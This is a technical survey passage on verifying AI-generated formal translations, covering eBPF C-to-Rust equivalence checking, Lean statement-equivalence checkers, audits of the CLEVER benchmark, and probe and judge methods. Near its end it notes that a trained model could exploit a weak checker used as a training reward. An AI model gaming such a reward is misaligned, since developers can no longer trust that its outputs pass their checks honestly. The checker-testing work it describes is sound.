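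Bounded checks can be exhaustive if the programs are bounded. *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) translates eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the Linux kernel. The kernel loads an eBPF program only if it can establish that the program's loops end. Heimdall can therefore follow every path through the compiled C and Rust programs and use a solver to check whether any input leads to different return values, stored data or output. It verified 109 of 115 translations completely and three in part. The other three were too large to analyse. Unlike R2C2, it produces no proof that a small proof checker could verify, so users have to trust the whole analysis.

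### When the C program is wrong

Heimdall requires results to be equal in both directions, but only for runs in which every call to the kernel's helper functions succeeds and uninitialised memory reads as zero. This resembles Leroy's version of refinement, which guarantees nothing about source programs that can have undefined behaviour.

The second condition lets a translation repair a common kind of leak. A C program that records shell commands filled in only part of an 84-byte record before sending all of it to the user. The rest contained whatever had been in memory, including addresses that attackers can use to locate the kernel. The Rust version sets the whole record to zero first, and under the condition the two versions count as equal. Refinement could accept this repair without a special condition if the formal account allowed uninitialised bytes to have any value, including zero.

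Under either approach, a translation must reproduce a bug whose behaviour is well defined. Another C program was meant to copy a 16-byte command name, but the programmer used the size of the name's address, which is 8 bytes, so the program cuts long names short on ordinary runs. A Rust version that copies the whole name is better, but it is not a refinement, and Heimdall reports a difference.

Dasu and colleagues point out that a counterexample shows only that the programs differ, not which one is wrong. Forcing the Rust version to match the C program would restore any bug that the translation had removed, while accepting every difference would hide mistranslations. Heimdall uses a language model to classify the fault as being in the translation or the source. If the fault is classified as a translation error, the system tries to repair the Rust version. If it is classified as a source bug,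 the system stops and reports it to the developer, who has to fix the C program before the two can pass as equivalent. Heimdall found nine bugs this way, and the maintainers have fixed eight.

The condition on helper calls can hide bugs. Many of the C programs ignored errors from these calls, and Dasu and colleagues count 137 places where the translation added the missing error check. The standard equivalence check assumes that the calls succeed, so it never runs the new error-handling code. A translation that corrupted its stored data whenever a call failed would pass. Users can switch the condition off to search for such bugs, but then every added error check can show up as a difference from the source, and somebody has to decide which differences are improvements.

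## Comparing two formal statements by restricting the proof

When an AI system translates an exercise from prose into Lean, a trusted Lean version (the reference) sometimes already exists. The checker then has to compare the AI's version (the candidate) with it. Correct versions of an exercise often differ in structure, so Theorem Labs' rule, which requires matching parts assembled in the same way, would reject many good candidates. Another approach is to ask for a proof that each statement implies the other, and accept only certain kinds of proof.

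The restriction is necessary because any two theorems in Mathlib, such as "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational", imply each other. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Lean now has a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so an unrestricted checker could accept that theorem as a match for 1 + 1 = 2.

### BEq and BEq+

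*Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes BEq, a method based on the idea that people see two statements as equivalent when a short argument connects them. BEq assumes one statement without proof, looks for a proof of the other that uses it, and then swaps the roles. A language model writes the proofs, but it may use only eleven of Lean's proof commands, such as those that introduce a variable, rewrite with an equation, or search the library for one fact that finishes the proof. It may not use Lean's stronger automation, such as its arithmetic solvers.

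One of their examples is the theorem that a finite group with an even number of elements has a non-identity element that is its own inverse. One version assumes that the size of the group is even, and the other assumes that it leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. The proof of the second version from the first uses the library fact that connects the two conditions, then applies the first version. On 200 pairs with expert labels, every pair that BEq accepted was equivalent, compared with 71 per cent for the best earlier method.

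Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, replaced the language model with a fixed sequence of attempts, which they call BEq+:

1. Run the library search, and accept the result only if it uses the assumed statement.
2. Match the goal's conclusion with that of the assumed statement, and prove the remaining differences with standard automation.
3. Derive the assumed statement's conclusion as an intermediate fact, and prove the goal from that.

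They also built ProofNetVerif, a test set of 3,752 candidates written by language models for undergraduate exercises, each with a reference and a human verdict on whether the candidate is faithful to the prose. BEq+ had a precision of 98.0 per cent (the share of accepted pairs that are equivalent) but a recall of only 48.3 per cent (the share of equivalent pairs that it accepts). Recall fell to 29.6 per cent for the longest references. With the library search alone, precision rose to 100 per cent and recall fell to 30.9 per cent.

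A checker that misses half the correct candidates can still rank translators. Across 65 combinations of model and method, the average BEq+ score correlated at 0.974 with human judgements of accuracy. A training reward, however, depends on each individual verdict. Wu and colleagues use the library search alone for their reward, so their model may often get no credit for a correct translation. They also use this check to choose training data. A model writes 16 versions of each statement, the check groups the equivalent ones, and they keep one version from the largest group.

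### Proofs that name a statement without using it

BEq and the first step of BEq+ require the assumed statement's name to appear in the proof, and the later steps of BEq+ insert it automatically. The name's presence does not guarantee that the two statements are equivalent. Li and colleagues show this with an exercise from Rudin's analysis textbook, for which BEq+ accepted a candidate that is true by definition. The reference statement is that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space lie inside two disjoint open sets, but the candidate is only that two closed sets with an empty intersection are disjoint.

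The script that proves the reference from the candidate has a step meant to derive "A and B are disjoint" from the candidate. But the reference already assumes this, so Lean uses the assumption instead. A library theorem about separating closed sets then proves the reference. The candidate's name appears in the script but not in the proof term that Lean's kernel checks.

In the other direction, the reference does appear in the proof term. But applying it requires first proving that A and B are disjoint, which was the goal. The rest of the proof derives the reference's conclusion from disjointness, then derives disjointness again from that conclusion. So a statement's name can appear in the proof term even when the proof didn't need the statement.

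Better provers find more proofs of this kind. Yu and colleagues ran BEq+ on 2,236 ProofNetVerif pairs that people had judged to be different. It wrongly accepted 2 pairs with its original search, 4 with help from the automated prover Aesop, and 16 with help from a language model. On 50 unrelated pairs chosen because Lean could prove both directions, it accepted 94 to 96 per cent.

### SemantEq: four kinds of allowed step

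Li and colleagues' relation, SemantEq, instead specifies in advance which steps may lead from one statement to another. Renaming variables and unfolding definitions are free. Every other step must be one of these:

- **Logical rearrangement** replaces part of a statement with something equivalent by logic alone. Both versions must contain the same basic claims, and each claim must be able to affect the truth of both. "P and Q" can become "Q and P", but P cannot become "P and (Q or not Q)".
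- **Bridge rewriting** uses a bridge, which is any library theorem that concludes with an equation or an "if and only if", except for laws of pure logic. The step replaces one side with the other, provided the library can prove the theorem's conditions in that context.
- **A change of variables** adds a new "for every y", or replaces "for every x" with one particular x, built from variables introduced earlier and the library's symbols.
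- **Structural weakening** drops part of an "and", adds an alternative with "or", replaces a specific example with "there exists", adds an assumption, or removes an assumption that the others imply by logic. Dropping, adding alternatives and replacing examples are allowed only where they weaken the whole statement, so not directly under a "not".

Each step produces a statement that follows from the previous one. Two statements P and Q are SemantEq if one chain of steps leads from P to Q and another leads from Q to P. The second chain is necessary because a change of variables or a weakening can lose information.

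An olympiad problem from 1996 gives a short example. Let S be the sum of 2k × sin(2k°) for k from 1 to 90. The reference states that (1/90) × S = 1/tan(1°), and the candidate divides each term of the sum by 90 instead. Two bridges connect them:

1. The rule (1/a) × b = b/a turns (1/90) × S into S/90.
2. The rule that division distributes over a finite sum moves the 90 into each term.

The same steps in reverse lead back to the reference. Neither step proves the trigonometric identity, which the chain carries over unchanged.

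Chains can also change the kind of number in a statement. Suppose the source statement is that P(n) holds for every natural number n. We can add "for every non-negative integer w" and then set n to w converted to a natural number. We then use a bridge, the fact that converting this number back gives w, to conclude that P(w) holds for every non-negative integer w.

### What the two propositions prove

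Li and colleagues prove that SemantEq is an equivalence relation and that any two statements it relates imply each other. They also prove, in their second proposition, that without bridges the steps match fewer pairs than logical equivalence does. For example, the theorem "every natural number is at least 0" is logically equivalent to a longer one that adds "and every natural number equals itself", because both are theorems.

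Suppose we reinterpret the symbols so that "at least" holds for every pair of numbers and "equals" holds for none. The shorter statement is still true, but the longer one is false. Rearrangements, changes of variables and weakenings are valid whatever the symbols mean, so no sequence of them can derive the longer statement from the shorter one.

This argument does not cover bridges. Li and colleagues concede that a bridge can connect any two statements that the library proves equivalent, provided that a library proof meets the bridge's conditions. Such a chain is easy to build for the two theorems about 5 and √2. Let A be the set of natural numbers x such that 5 is prime, and B the set of natural numbers x such that √2 is irrational. Both conditions are true and neither mentions x, so both sets contain every natural number. The bridge is the theorem that if A is a subset of B, then A ∩ B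 = A.

1. By the definition of A, "5 is prime" becomes "0 is in A".
2. The library can prove that A is a subset of B, because it can prove that √2 is irrational. The bridge then turns "0 is in A" into "0 is in A ∩ B".
3. By definition, this is "5 is prime and √2 is irrational".
4. Dropping the first part leaves "√2 is irrational".

Swapping A and B gives the chain in the other direction. The pair that Li and colleagues use to introduce the problem therefore satisfies the relation as defined, and a checker has to be stricter than the definition to reject it.

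### Four audits of the proof

Their first program, SemantEq-Eval, searches for chains without a language model and takes a median of two seconds per pair on a laptop. It is stricter about bridges, and can meet their conditions using only the assumptions already available, a fixed set of rewriting rules and a few simple facts about numbers. It therefore can't find the chain above, which requires a proof that √2 is irrational.

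The search still relies on Lean's own automation, which can take unintended routes, so the program also runs four audits:

- **Relevance** runs before the search. It splits the goal into parts and tries to prove each part that the assumed statement does not itself assert. If it can prove one without the assumed statement, it rejects that direction.
- **Proof-term grading** opens the complete proof and classifies every fact in it. It allows the assumed statement, logical rules, bridges and a few other harmless kinds of fact.
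- **The explosion check** rejects a proof that derives a contradiction and concludes the goal from it, though it allows ordinary proofs of "not P" that assume P.
- **Replay** repeats the successful transformation without the assumed statement, and rejects the proof if it still works.

For example, let the reference be "√2 is irrational" and the candidate "√2 is irrational and 2 + 2 = 4". The candidate can be weakened to the reference. In the other direction, the relevance audit shows that 2 + 2 = 4 is not part of the reference and that Lean can prove it by calculation, so the program rejects the pair.

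The explosion check handles pairs such as "some natural number is both even and not even" and "some real number is both 0 and not 0". Both statements are false, so each implies the other, just as two unsatisfiable specifications are equivalent because no program satisfies either.

### Results on ProofNetVerif

Li and colleagues compared SemantEq-Eval with BEq+ on the 1,303 test pairs that work in their version of Lean. They used both the original labels and their own revised ones:

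| Labels | Checker | Equivalent pairs accepted | Different pairs accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SemantEq-Eval | 242 of 471 | 0 of 832 | 100% | 51.4% |
| Original | BEq+ | 230 of 471 | 8 of 832 | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| Revised | SemantEq-Eval | 242 of 369 | 0 of 934 | 100% | 65.6% |
| Revised | BEq+ | 228 of 369 | 10 of 934 | 95.8% | 61.8% |

The revision changed 102 labels, all from "equivalent" to "different", because the reviewers looked only at pairs labelled "equivalent". They reviewed 88 of these pairs because SemantEq-Eval never accepted them and a second program, described below, certified at most one direction. Although a person made every final decision, choosing pairs this way could only raise SemantEq-Eval's recall, because relabelling a pair it had missed removes a miss. The original labels are the safer basis for comparison. On those, SemantEq-Eval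 still has a small advantage, accepting 12 more equivalent pairs than BEq+ and making no false acceptances.

Some of the changes reflect a different question rather than a mistake. The original labels record whether a candidate is faithful to the prose. For example, one of Rudin's exercises concerns ordered sets, which in his book are sets where any two elements can be compared. The reference drops that requirement, so a candidate that keeps it is faithful to the book but weaker than the reference. Yu and colleagues reviewed the pairs from the whole benchmark using their own criterion and disputed 340 of 1,127 "equivalent" labels. Recall figures on this benchmark therefore depend heavily on what the reviewers count as equivalent.

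Li and colleagues know of one pair that SemantEq-Eval wrongly accepted, among those they did not score. The candidate adds an ordering to a space but never uses it in the conclusion, and Lean's automation supplied an ordering that the reference doesn't have.

### Auditing proofs by a language model

A longer search hardly helps. With 8.9 times as much computing time, the search accepted at most three more of 407 equivalent pairs, which included some from other sources. Many of the missed pairs require a new object or equation, which the search cannot create.

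A language model can make both, so Li and colleagues had GPT 5.6 Sol write the proofs and built a second program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, to check them. The program classifies each place in the proof term by whether it produces the goal, supplies something to the assumed statement, or justifies a rewrite. A library fact may be acceptable as the reason for a rewrite but not as a direct proof of the goal.

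One rejected proof concerns the centre of a group, which consists of the elements that commute with every other element. In the reference, the centre of a product of two groups is isomorphic to the product of their centres. In the candidate, the two are equal as sets. The model's proof of the candidate mentions the reference but doesn't use it, and finishes with a library theorem identical to the candidate. This theorem is an equation, so it could serve as a bridge that converts one statement into another, but here it proves the candidate directly.

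Another rejected proof uses the assumed statement, but applies it to an unexpected object. Rudin's exercise is to show that any lower bound x of a nonempty set is at most any upper bound y. The model had to prove this for all partial orders, assuming the candidate, which covers only orders where any two elements can be compared. It applied the candidate to the two truth values, with false below true. This gave "true is at most the truth value of x ≤ y", which means that x ≤ y. The proof is valid, but the auditor rejects it because the reference contains no ordering of truth values.

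The instructions to the model affected how many proofs passed. When Li and colleagues asked for the shortest proof by any means, the auditor certified 309 of the 407 equivalent pairs in both directions. When they asked the model to derive every part of the goal from the assumed statement, the auditor certified 330. SemantEq-Eval accepted 266 and BEq+ accepted 245. Adding the pairs that only SemantEq-Eval accepted to the auditor's 330 gives 341, or 83.8 per cent.

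The auditor certified none of the 104 different pairs, although the model wrote compiling proofs in both directions for more than 40 of them under each of the two prompts that allowed any proof. This result is weaker than it looks. At least 88 of the 104 pairs came up for review partly because the auditor had not certified both directions. A pair it had wrongly certified would have been less likely to come up for review and to count as different. Li and colleagues ran the model only on pairs originally labelled "equivalent". A better test would run it on the 832 pairs that people had labelled "different" from the start.

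### Dependence on the library

Li and colleagues assume that a mature library's equations and "if and only if" theorems connect different ways of saying the same thing. Mathlib does not always fit this assumption. For example, the fact that natural numbers are non-negative is neither an equation nor an "if and only if", so it is not a bridge. A chain from a statement about non-negative integers back to one about natural numbers has to go through two other library theorems.

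The auditor is more lenient and allows a library fact to meet one of the assumed statement's conditions. A stricter setting rejects such a fact unless it uses the goal's own assumptions, which lowers the best result from 330 pairs to 323.

The auditor also allows any library fact in the justification of a rewrite, and the chain from "5 is prime" to "√2 is irrational" has its proof about √2 hidden in such a justification. Other checks might still catch that chain, but anyone who plans to use the auditor as a reward should test it on the chain first. They should also pin the Mathlib version, since a new theorem in the library can change a verdict.

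### Rejected rewordings and faulty references

The auditor missed 77 equivalent pairs under the best prompt. The model had no working proof in at least one direction for 20 of them. For the other 57, it had proofs that compiled, but the auditor rejected at least one.

Even people may disagree about which translations to reject. A 1983 olympiad problem asks for all functions on the positive real numbers that satisfy certain conditions, and the answer is 1/x. The reference uses a type that contains only positive numbers. The candidate uses all real numbers and lists "f(x) is positive for positive x" among the conditions that hold exactly when f is the solution, so it includes the claim that the solution is positive, which is not in the reference. Li and colleagues first counted the two as equivalent but reversed that decision after four rounds of revision failed to satisfy the auditor. When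 they made positivity an assumption instead, both directions eventually passed. Many mathematicians would probably accept either version.

Yu and colleagues' own checker, ACE, restricts the structure of the statements instead of the proof. It matches the variables one to one, then requires one proof that the assumptions are equivalent and another, which cannot use the assumptions, that the conclusions are equivalent. If there are no assumptions, it compares the two sides of each equation or inequality, so 1 = 1 does not match 2 = 2. ACE accepted none of the 50 unrelated pairs. But it accepted at most 58.6 per cent of the 787 pairs that Yu and colleagues considered equivalent, and classified almost a third as different. For example, it rejects a candidate that replaces "x is nilpotent" with the definition, "some power of x is 0".

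ACE's definition also has a gap, because it accepts "if n > 0, then n + 0 = n" and "if n > 0, then n × 1 = n" as equivalent. The two statements have the same assumption, and their conclusions are provably equivalent because both hold without it.

*ASSESS* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection to proof-based checks: they give no partial credit when a proof fails. A similarity score may help rank bad translations, but it cannot certify that a translation is good.

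All of these methods depend on the reference being correct. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 Lean references in ProofNet, the collection ProofNetVerif is based on. They made three passes, each time reading every statement, searching for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, and running an automated prover to see whether its proofs relied on a flaw.

Even so, some of the references that Yu and colleagues quote from ProofNetVerif are doubtful. One exercise is to prove that a ring is commutative if x³ = x for every element x. The reference's conclusion is only that some commutative ring structure exists on the same set. Every nonempty set has such a structure, so the assumption about x³ isn't needed. The candidate has the correct conclusion, that the ring's own multiplication is commutative. A checker that compares the two should reject the candidate and would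 accept a copy of the faulty reference.

### Test pairs for any checker

To test their audits, Li and colleagues assembled 100 pairs that should fail. The table shows how many each program accepted:

| Kind of pair | Pairs | BEq+ | SemantEq-Eval without audits | SemantEq-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from ProofNetVerif | 50 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| A true statement with an extra claim | 18 | 18 | 17 | 0 |
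| Two theorems about the same objects | 14 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| A statement and an unrelated true fact | 14 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Contradictory assumptions | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 54 | 35 | 0 |

The total for BEq+ includes ten benchmark pairs that Li and colleagues selected because BEq+ had accepted them, so the 50 constructed pairs are a fairer test. BEq+ accepted 44 of those. Removing only the relevance audit let 19 of the 100 pairs through, compared with 8 for proof-term grading, 3 for the explosion check and 2 for the replay. Since Li and colleagues built both the pairs and the audits, the zero in the last column shows that the audits work as intended, but not how well they would catch an exploit that nobody has thought of.

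The same kinds of pair can test any checker that compares a candidate with a reference:

1. Take real references and write a partner of each kind. Use added claims and partner theorems that the library can prove easily, so that a rejection cannot be due to a weak prover.
2. Add small changes of meaning, such as replacing "group" with "commutative group". Yu and colleagues made 50 such pairs, and a language-model judge that compares candidates with the prose accepted 42 per cent of them.
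3. Add correct rewordings of the same references, with reordered assumptions, unfolded definitions or a different number type. Without these, a checker that rejects everything would get a perfect score.
4. Add pairs aimed at the checker's own definition, such as the two theorems about 5 and √2 for SemantEq and the two statements about n > 0 for ACE.
5. Run the test with several provers, including the strongest available, and tell them to find the shortest proof by any means. If false acceptances rise with the strength of the prover, the rule for accepting proofs is too weak.

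If the checker also provides a training reward, its developers should repeat the test with the trained model as the prover and add any new exploit they find to the set.

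## Specifications and reasoning that start from prose

No theorem can relate a Lean specification to a paragraph of English, because theorems relate only formal statements. Mensfelt and colleagues write that a fully formal check of such a translation "appears impossible even in principle". A checker can instead compare the translation with a reference, test its consequences, or ask a person or an AI to judge it. This can be easy in narrow cases. For example, if the prose describes a game in which two players each choose between two moves, a program can look up all four payoffs in the translation and compare them with the right ones. But somebody has to write a separate test for each class of problem, and most specifications cover infinitely many inputs.

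### The audit of CLEVER

Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, built a benchmark around references. They took 161 short programming problems from HumanEval, an older set of Python exercises, and wrote a Lean specification for each by hand. An AI system then has four tasks:

1. Write a Lean specification from the English description, without seeing the reference.
2. Prove that this specification is equivalent to the reference.
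3. Write a program in Lean.
4. Prove that the program meets the reference.

The best systems at the time completed all four of CLEVER's tasks for one problem. *VERINA* (2025), which introduced a similar benchmark, objected that CLEVER's second task assumes the reference specification is neither too strong nor too weak. CLEVER's annotators had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 reviewing each other's work.

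Sosso and colleagues audited the benchmark with three agent systems, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. An agent that could not prove an equivalence had to decide whether its own specification was wrong, the reference was wrong, or both were defensible readings of the description. It also had to give an argument or a counterexample. The researchers merged the verdicts from three runs of Claude, the strongest system:

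| Verdict | Entries |
|---|---|
| Faulty reference | 80 |
| Sound reference that the checker matched at least once | 65 |
| Sound reference, but every valid specification followed a different reading | 13 |
| No valid specification from Claude | 2 |
| Sound reference that relies on a faulty definition | 1 |

Claude wrote an arguably valid specification for 159 of the 161 entries (98.8 per cent), but the checker accepted only 67. Most of the gap came from faulty references. Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contain mistakes in Lean, such as missing brackets that change what a formula means. Others misstate the task. One describes decrypting a message instead of encrypting it, and another specifies the smallest prime in a list instead of the largest.

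The CLEVER team reviewed the findings on all 80 faulty references and all 13 alternative readings, accepted every one, and is correcting the benchmark. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose verdicts did not enter the table, between them flagged the reference as faulty in 77 of the 81 entries with a faulty reference or definition. They also flagged it in 8 of the 80 other entries, so an agent's flag is not conclusive on its own. The 98.8 per cent figure has weaker support because it rests on the agents' own judgement of their specifications, which Sosso and colleagues inspected but the CLEVER team did not confirm.

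### Descriptions with more than one reading

The 13 disputed entries show a problem with references that better proofreading would not fix. In two of them, the output is a list, and the description does not specify whether the order matters. The reference accepts any order, while the agents' specifications require the order of the input. Both are reasonable, but they are not equivalent, so the checker rejects the agents' specifications.

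Sosso and colleagues gave Claude detailed guidelines and worked examples to help it guess the intended reading. This raised the number of valid specifications from 147 to 157, but the number accepted fell from 59 to 56. They then asked Claude to write out every admissible reading of each of 105 entries. It produced 290 candidates, and 15 of them, covering 11 entries, matched the reference.

Guessing works badly because each yes-or-no choice that a description leaves open doubles the number of possible readings. Six such choices give 64 readings, and Claude could submit at most four. About half of the differences that the researchers classified concern edge cases, such as how to handle an empty list or a negative number.

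The checker needs more information from whoever wrote the description. Sosso and colleagues suggest wording the description more precisely, fixing the types of the inputs and outputs in advance, or having an AI judge look for competing readings before scoring. Mensfelt and colleagues favour systems that ask the user about ambiguous terms. A person can answer a question such as "may the output be in any order?" in seconds, whereas proof search cannot supply the answer.

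### Specifications that no program can meet

CLEVER's equivalence theorem has the following form, where P(f, x) means that program f meets specification P on input x:

for every program f, (P(f, x) for all x) if and only if (Q(f, x) for all x).

If no program meets P on all inputs and none meets Q on all inputs, then both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every f, so the theorem holds regardless of what P and Q specify.

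A single impossible input is enough to cause this. Take a function of two natural numbers, n and d, and these two specifications:

- P: d is greater than 0, and f(n, d) is the remainder of n on division by d.
- Q: d is greater than 0, and f(n, d) is n + d.

Both specifications require d to be greater than 0, which no program can guarantee because d is an input. When d is 0, every program fails both, so CLEVER's theorem accepts addition as a translation of taking the remainder.

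The intended specification was probably "if d is greater than 0, then f(n, d) is the remainder", which requires nothing when d is 0. Sosso and colleagues count 15 references with this kind of mistake. Claude also proved two equivalences that were empty in this way. In one, both specifications were impossible to meet on badly formed input. The other was empty because a definition supplied with the benchmark gives no value for division by zero.

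Sosso and colleagues propose two repairs. One is to require the specifications to agree input by input:

for every program f and every input x, P(f, x) if and only if Q(f, x).

This version rejects the example. On the inputs 7 and 3, a program that returns 1 meets P but not Q, which requires 10.

But it still accepts two specifications as equivalent when both are impossible to satisfy on every input. Suppose one requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input list and also to have one more element than it, while the other requires the output to be the input list reversed and also to have one element fewer. No output satisfies either specification, so they agree on every program and every input.

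Input-by-input equivalence can also reject a good translation, because a specification may mention the program's results on other inputs. Thakur and colleagues give a Fibonacci specification as an example of one that reveals the implementation. It requires f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and, for every larger n, f(n) = f(n − 2) + f(n − 1). A program meets it on all inputs exactly when it meets the specification that f(n) is the nth Fibonacci number on all inputs. But the two specifications can disagree on a single input. If f returns 0 for every input, it meets the recurrence at n = 2, because 0 = 0 + 0, but fails the other specification there, because the Fibonacci number for n = 2 is 1.

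The other repair is to require a witness, a program with a proof that it meets the specification on all inputs. Sosso and colleagues require a witness for each specification, but one is enough given CLEVER's theorem, which implies that if f meets P on all inputs, it also meets Q on all inputs.

| Pair of specifications | CLEVER's theorem | Input by input | CLEVER's theorem and a witness |
|---|---|---|---|
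| Remainder and sum, both impossible when d is 0 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Two specifications impossible on every input | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Fibonacci numbers by recurrence and by definition | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

The witness is the better repair, and it has become practical. Over two runs, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met Claude's own specification for 154 of the 161 entries. For some faithful specifications, however, nobody can supply a witness. A witness for one entry in CLEVER would essentially require a proof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that a simple process on whole numbers always reaches 1. A checker could report such pairs as undecided.

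### Specifications that accept wrong programs

A witness does not reveal that a specification is too weak, because weak specifications are easy to meet. One problem in CLEVER asks for a function that returns true if a list reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most w, and false otherwise. The reference has four conditions:

- If the result is true, the list reads the same in both directions.
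- If the result is true, the sum is at most w.
- If the list does not read the same in both directions, the result is false.
- If the sum is greater than w, the result is false.

The last two conditions only restate the first two, and none of the four ever requires the result to be true, so a program that always returns false meets them all. Thakur and colleagues present this specification as an example of good practice.

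Writing a program does not reliably expose such a gap. Claude proved programs correct for 34 of the 81 entries that had a faulty reference or definition.

Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, look for such gaps with property-based testing, in which a program generates many values in search of one that breaks a stated property. They start from test cases, each with an input and the expected output, and check that:

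1. the input meets the specification's conditions on inputs
2. the specification accepts the expected output
3. the specification accepts no other output for that input.

For the last check, the program tries random outputs and small changes to the expected one. It flips a Boolean, adds a little to a number, or deletes an element from a list.

In their example, a function has to decide whether a list can be produced by rotating a sorted list. A draft specification stated that the list has this property if the result is true. For the input [1, 2, 3], the expected result is true. The test replaces it with false, which the draft also accepts because it places no condition on a false result. Changing "if" to "if and only if" makes the specification reject false for this input.

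These tests found 18 problems in CLEVER's published references and 13 in VERINA's within a day on one laptop. The VERINA tests took nine minutes. Comparing specifications with the help of an AI prover took about eight hours and brought the total for VERINA to 16.

The two studies of CLEVER mostly agree where they overlap. Sosso and colleagues list as faulty 13 of the 16 references that Feng and colleagues call too weak. Another two of the 16 are the references that accept a list in any order, which Sosso and colleagues consider defensible. The test reports these two because it assumes that each input has only one right output, so it suits tasks with a single answer but not a task such as "find any route between two towns".

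The tests missed most of the 80 faulty references, including the one that accepts a program that always returns false. Their results also depend on which cases are tested, and three of the specifications that Feng and colleagues' own system wrote were too strict in unusual cases that no test covered. In that system, a language model writes both the specification and the test cases, so a misreading of the prose can affect both. Still, the tests caught two of seven errors that an AI judge had missed, and they take few resources to run.

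### Probing the consequences

Most translations have no reference to compare against. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) check them through their consequences. A language model writes probes, which are statements that should or should not follow from the prose. The system translates the probes into Lean and tries to prove or refute that each one follows from the candidate translation.

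A function that is continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. If the candidate version of this theorem leaves out the word "closed", one probe is to check it against the function 1/x on the open interval from 0 to 1. The candidate implies that 1/x is uniformly continuous there, which is false, so the probe exposes the missing condition.

To find useful probes, the system alters the prose by fixed rules, for example by dropping an assumption or swapping "for every" and "there exists". It then asks the model for statements that distinguish the original from the altered version. Mohammad and Sheikh compared this with other checks, setting each to raise false alarms on about 3 per cent of faithful translations:

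| Check | Mistranslations detected |
|---|---|
| Probes | 89.6% |
| AI judge | 63.3% |
| Translating back into prose and comparing | 58.9% |
| Rejecting whatever Lean's automation cannot prove | 41.2% |

The comparison is biased towards the probes, because the researchers also used fixed rules to make the test's mistranslations, which covered the same four kinds of error that the probes target. On 384 translations by a language model, the probes had a smaller but still clear advantage over the AI judge. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the probes agreed with experts at 0.77 and the AI judge at 0.58. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.81.

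A more serious problem is that the definition behind the method accepts Mohammad and Sheikh's own example of a bad translation. They call a candidate faithful if it is provably equivalent to what competent mathematicians would write. In their example, the original theorem says that a continuous function f on a suitable set K reaches a maximum, so some x in K has f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y in K. The bad version says that for every y in K, some x in K has f(x) ≥ f(y), which is trivial because x can be y. Both are theorems, so they are provably equivalent.

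Likewise, both versions imply every true probe and no false one, so a perfect prover would find no difference between them. The method can tell two theorems apart only because it gives Lean's automation at most 30 seconds per question, so a stronger prover could make it worse at telling them apart.

In another of Mohammad and Sheikh's cases, the system accepted a false statement. The source statement is that a structure-preserving map between groups is injective (sends different elements to different elements) if it sends only the identity to the identity. The candidate replaces groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses, and this makes the statement false. For example, the map that sends a pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b preserves addition and sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the replacement as a change of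 convention that no probe can detect, but a probe about this map would have exposed the error.

*HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems in Chinese, uses a related check for translations that are too weak. A program generates a situation that the formal version allows, describes it in the vocabulary of the source, and asks an independent checker to find a sentence in the source that forbids it. A reviewer can confirm the finding by reading one situation and one sentence. For the faulty CLEVER reference, the check could produce a case where the answer is false for a short list that reads the same in both directions and has a small sum, although the description forbids that answer.

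### Agreement between translations

Another way to work without a reference is to translate the same text several times and compare the results. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) does this for temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. It groups equivalent translations and measures reliability by the size of the largest group.

Checking whether translations agree can catch random slips, but not a misreading that all the translations share. One CLEVER problem asks for a root of a polynomial of odd degree. Every specification the agents wrote required an exact root, since the description does not mention approximation. But the benchmark requires the function to return a fraction, and some of these polynomials, such as x³ + 2, have no root that is a fraction, so the agents had agreed on a specification that no program could meet.

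*Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) counts agreement between translations as evidence only if they come from independent sources. For the instructions of a RISC-V processor, one translator can work from the manual and another from a separate formal model of the processor. Two translators that work from the same manual never count as independent, however different they are. People can always build more translators, but they soon run out of independent sources. A short programming exercise, for example, may have only its description and a few worked examples.

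### Back-translation and AI judges

In back-translation, a model turns the formal statement back into prose, and a person or another model compares the result with the original, so a person checking the translation doesn't need to know Lean. The comparison misses an error in the first translation if the second undoes it, for instance because the model recognises a famous theorem and writes down its usual form. The *SemantEq* paper cites Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), who found a large disagreement between manual review and a judge based on back-translation on a set of competition problems.

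*Relative formalization in Isabelle/HOL of a result in inverse problems* (2026) combines back-translation with other checks. The project translated a research result into Isabelle, taking theorems from the literature as assumptions, and two AI models had to approve every translation. The author fixed the main statement before proof work began so that the AI could not make it easier to prove, although the translations later needed one revision. An AI agent also spent 24 hours trying to derive a contradiction from the assumed theorems. The paper prints the formal statements beside two independent back-translations so readers can judge them for themselves.

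An AI judge can also compare the formal statement with the prose directly. The judge in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) first copies each condition and conclusion from the source as a separate item. It then compares the items with the formal version three times and rejects the translation if it votes "unfaithful" at least twice. Listing the items separately makes it harder to overlook a missing condition. The developers finished the judge's instructions after measuring how well it agreed with people, so the measured agreement may be too high.

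*ReForm* reports that such judges got 14 per cent of verdicts wrong on 859 items labelled by experts. A judge's overall acceptance rate can still be close to the human rate, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. On two benchmarks, people accepted 86.1 and 69.4 per cent of translations, while the AI judge accepted 87.7 and 65.6 per cent.

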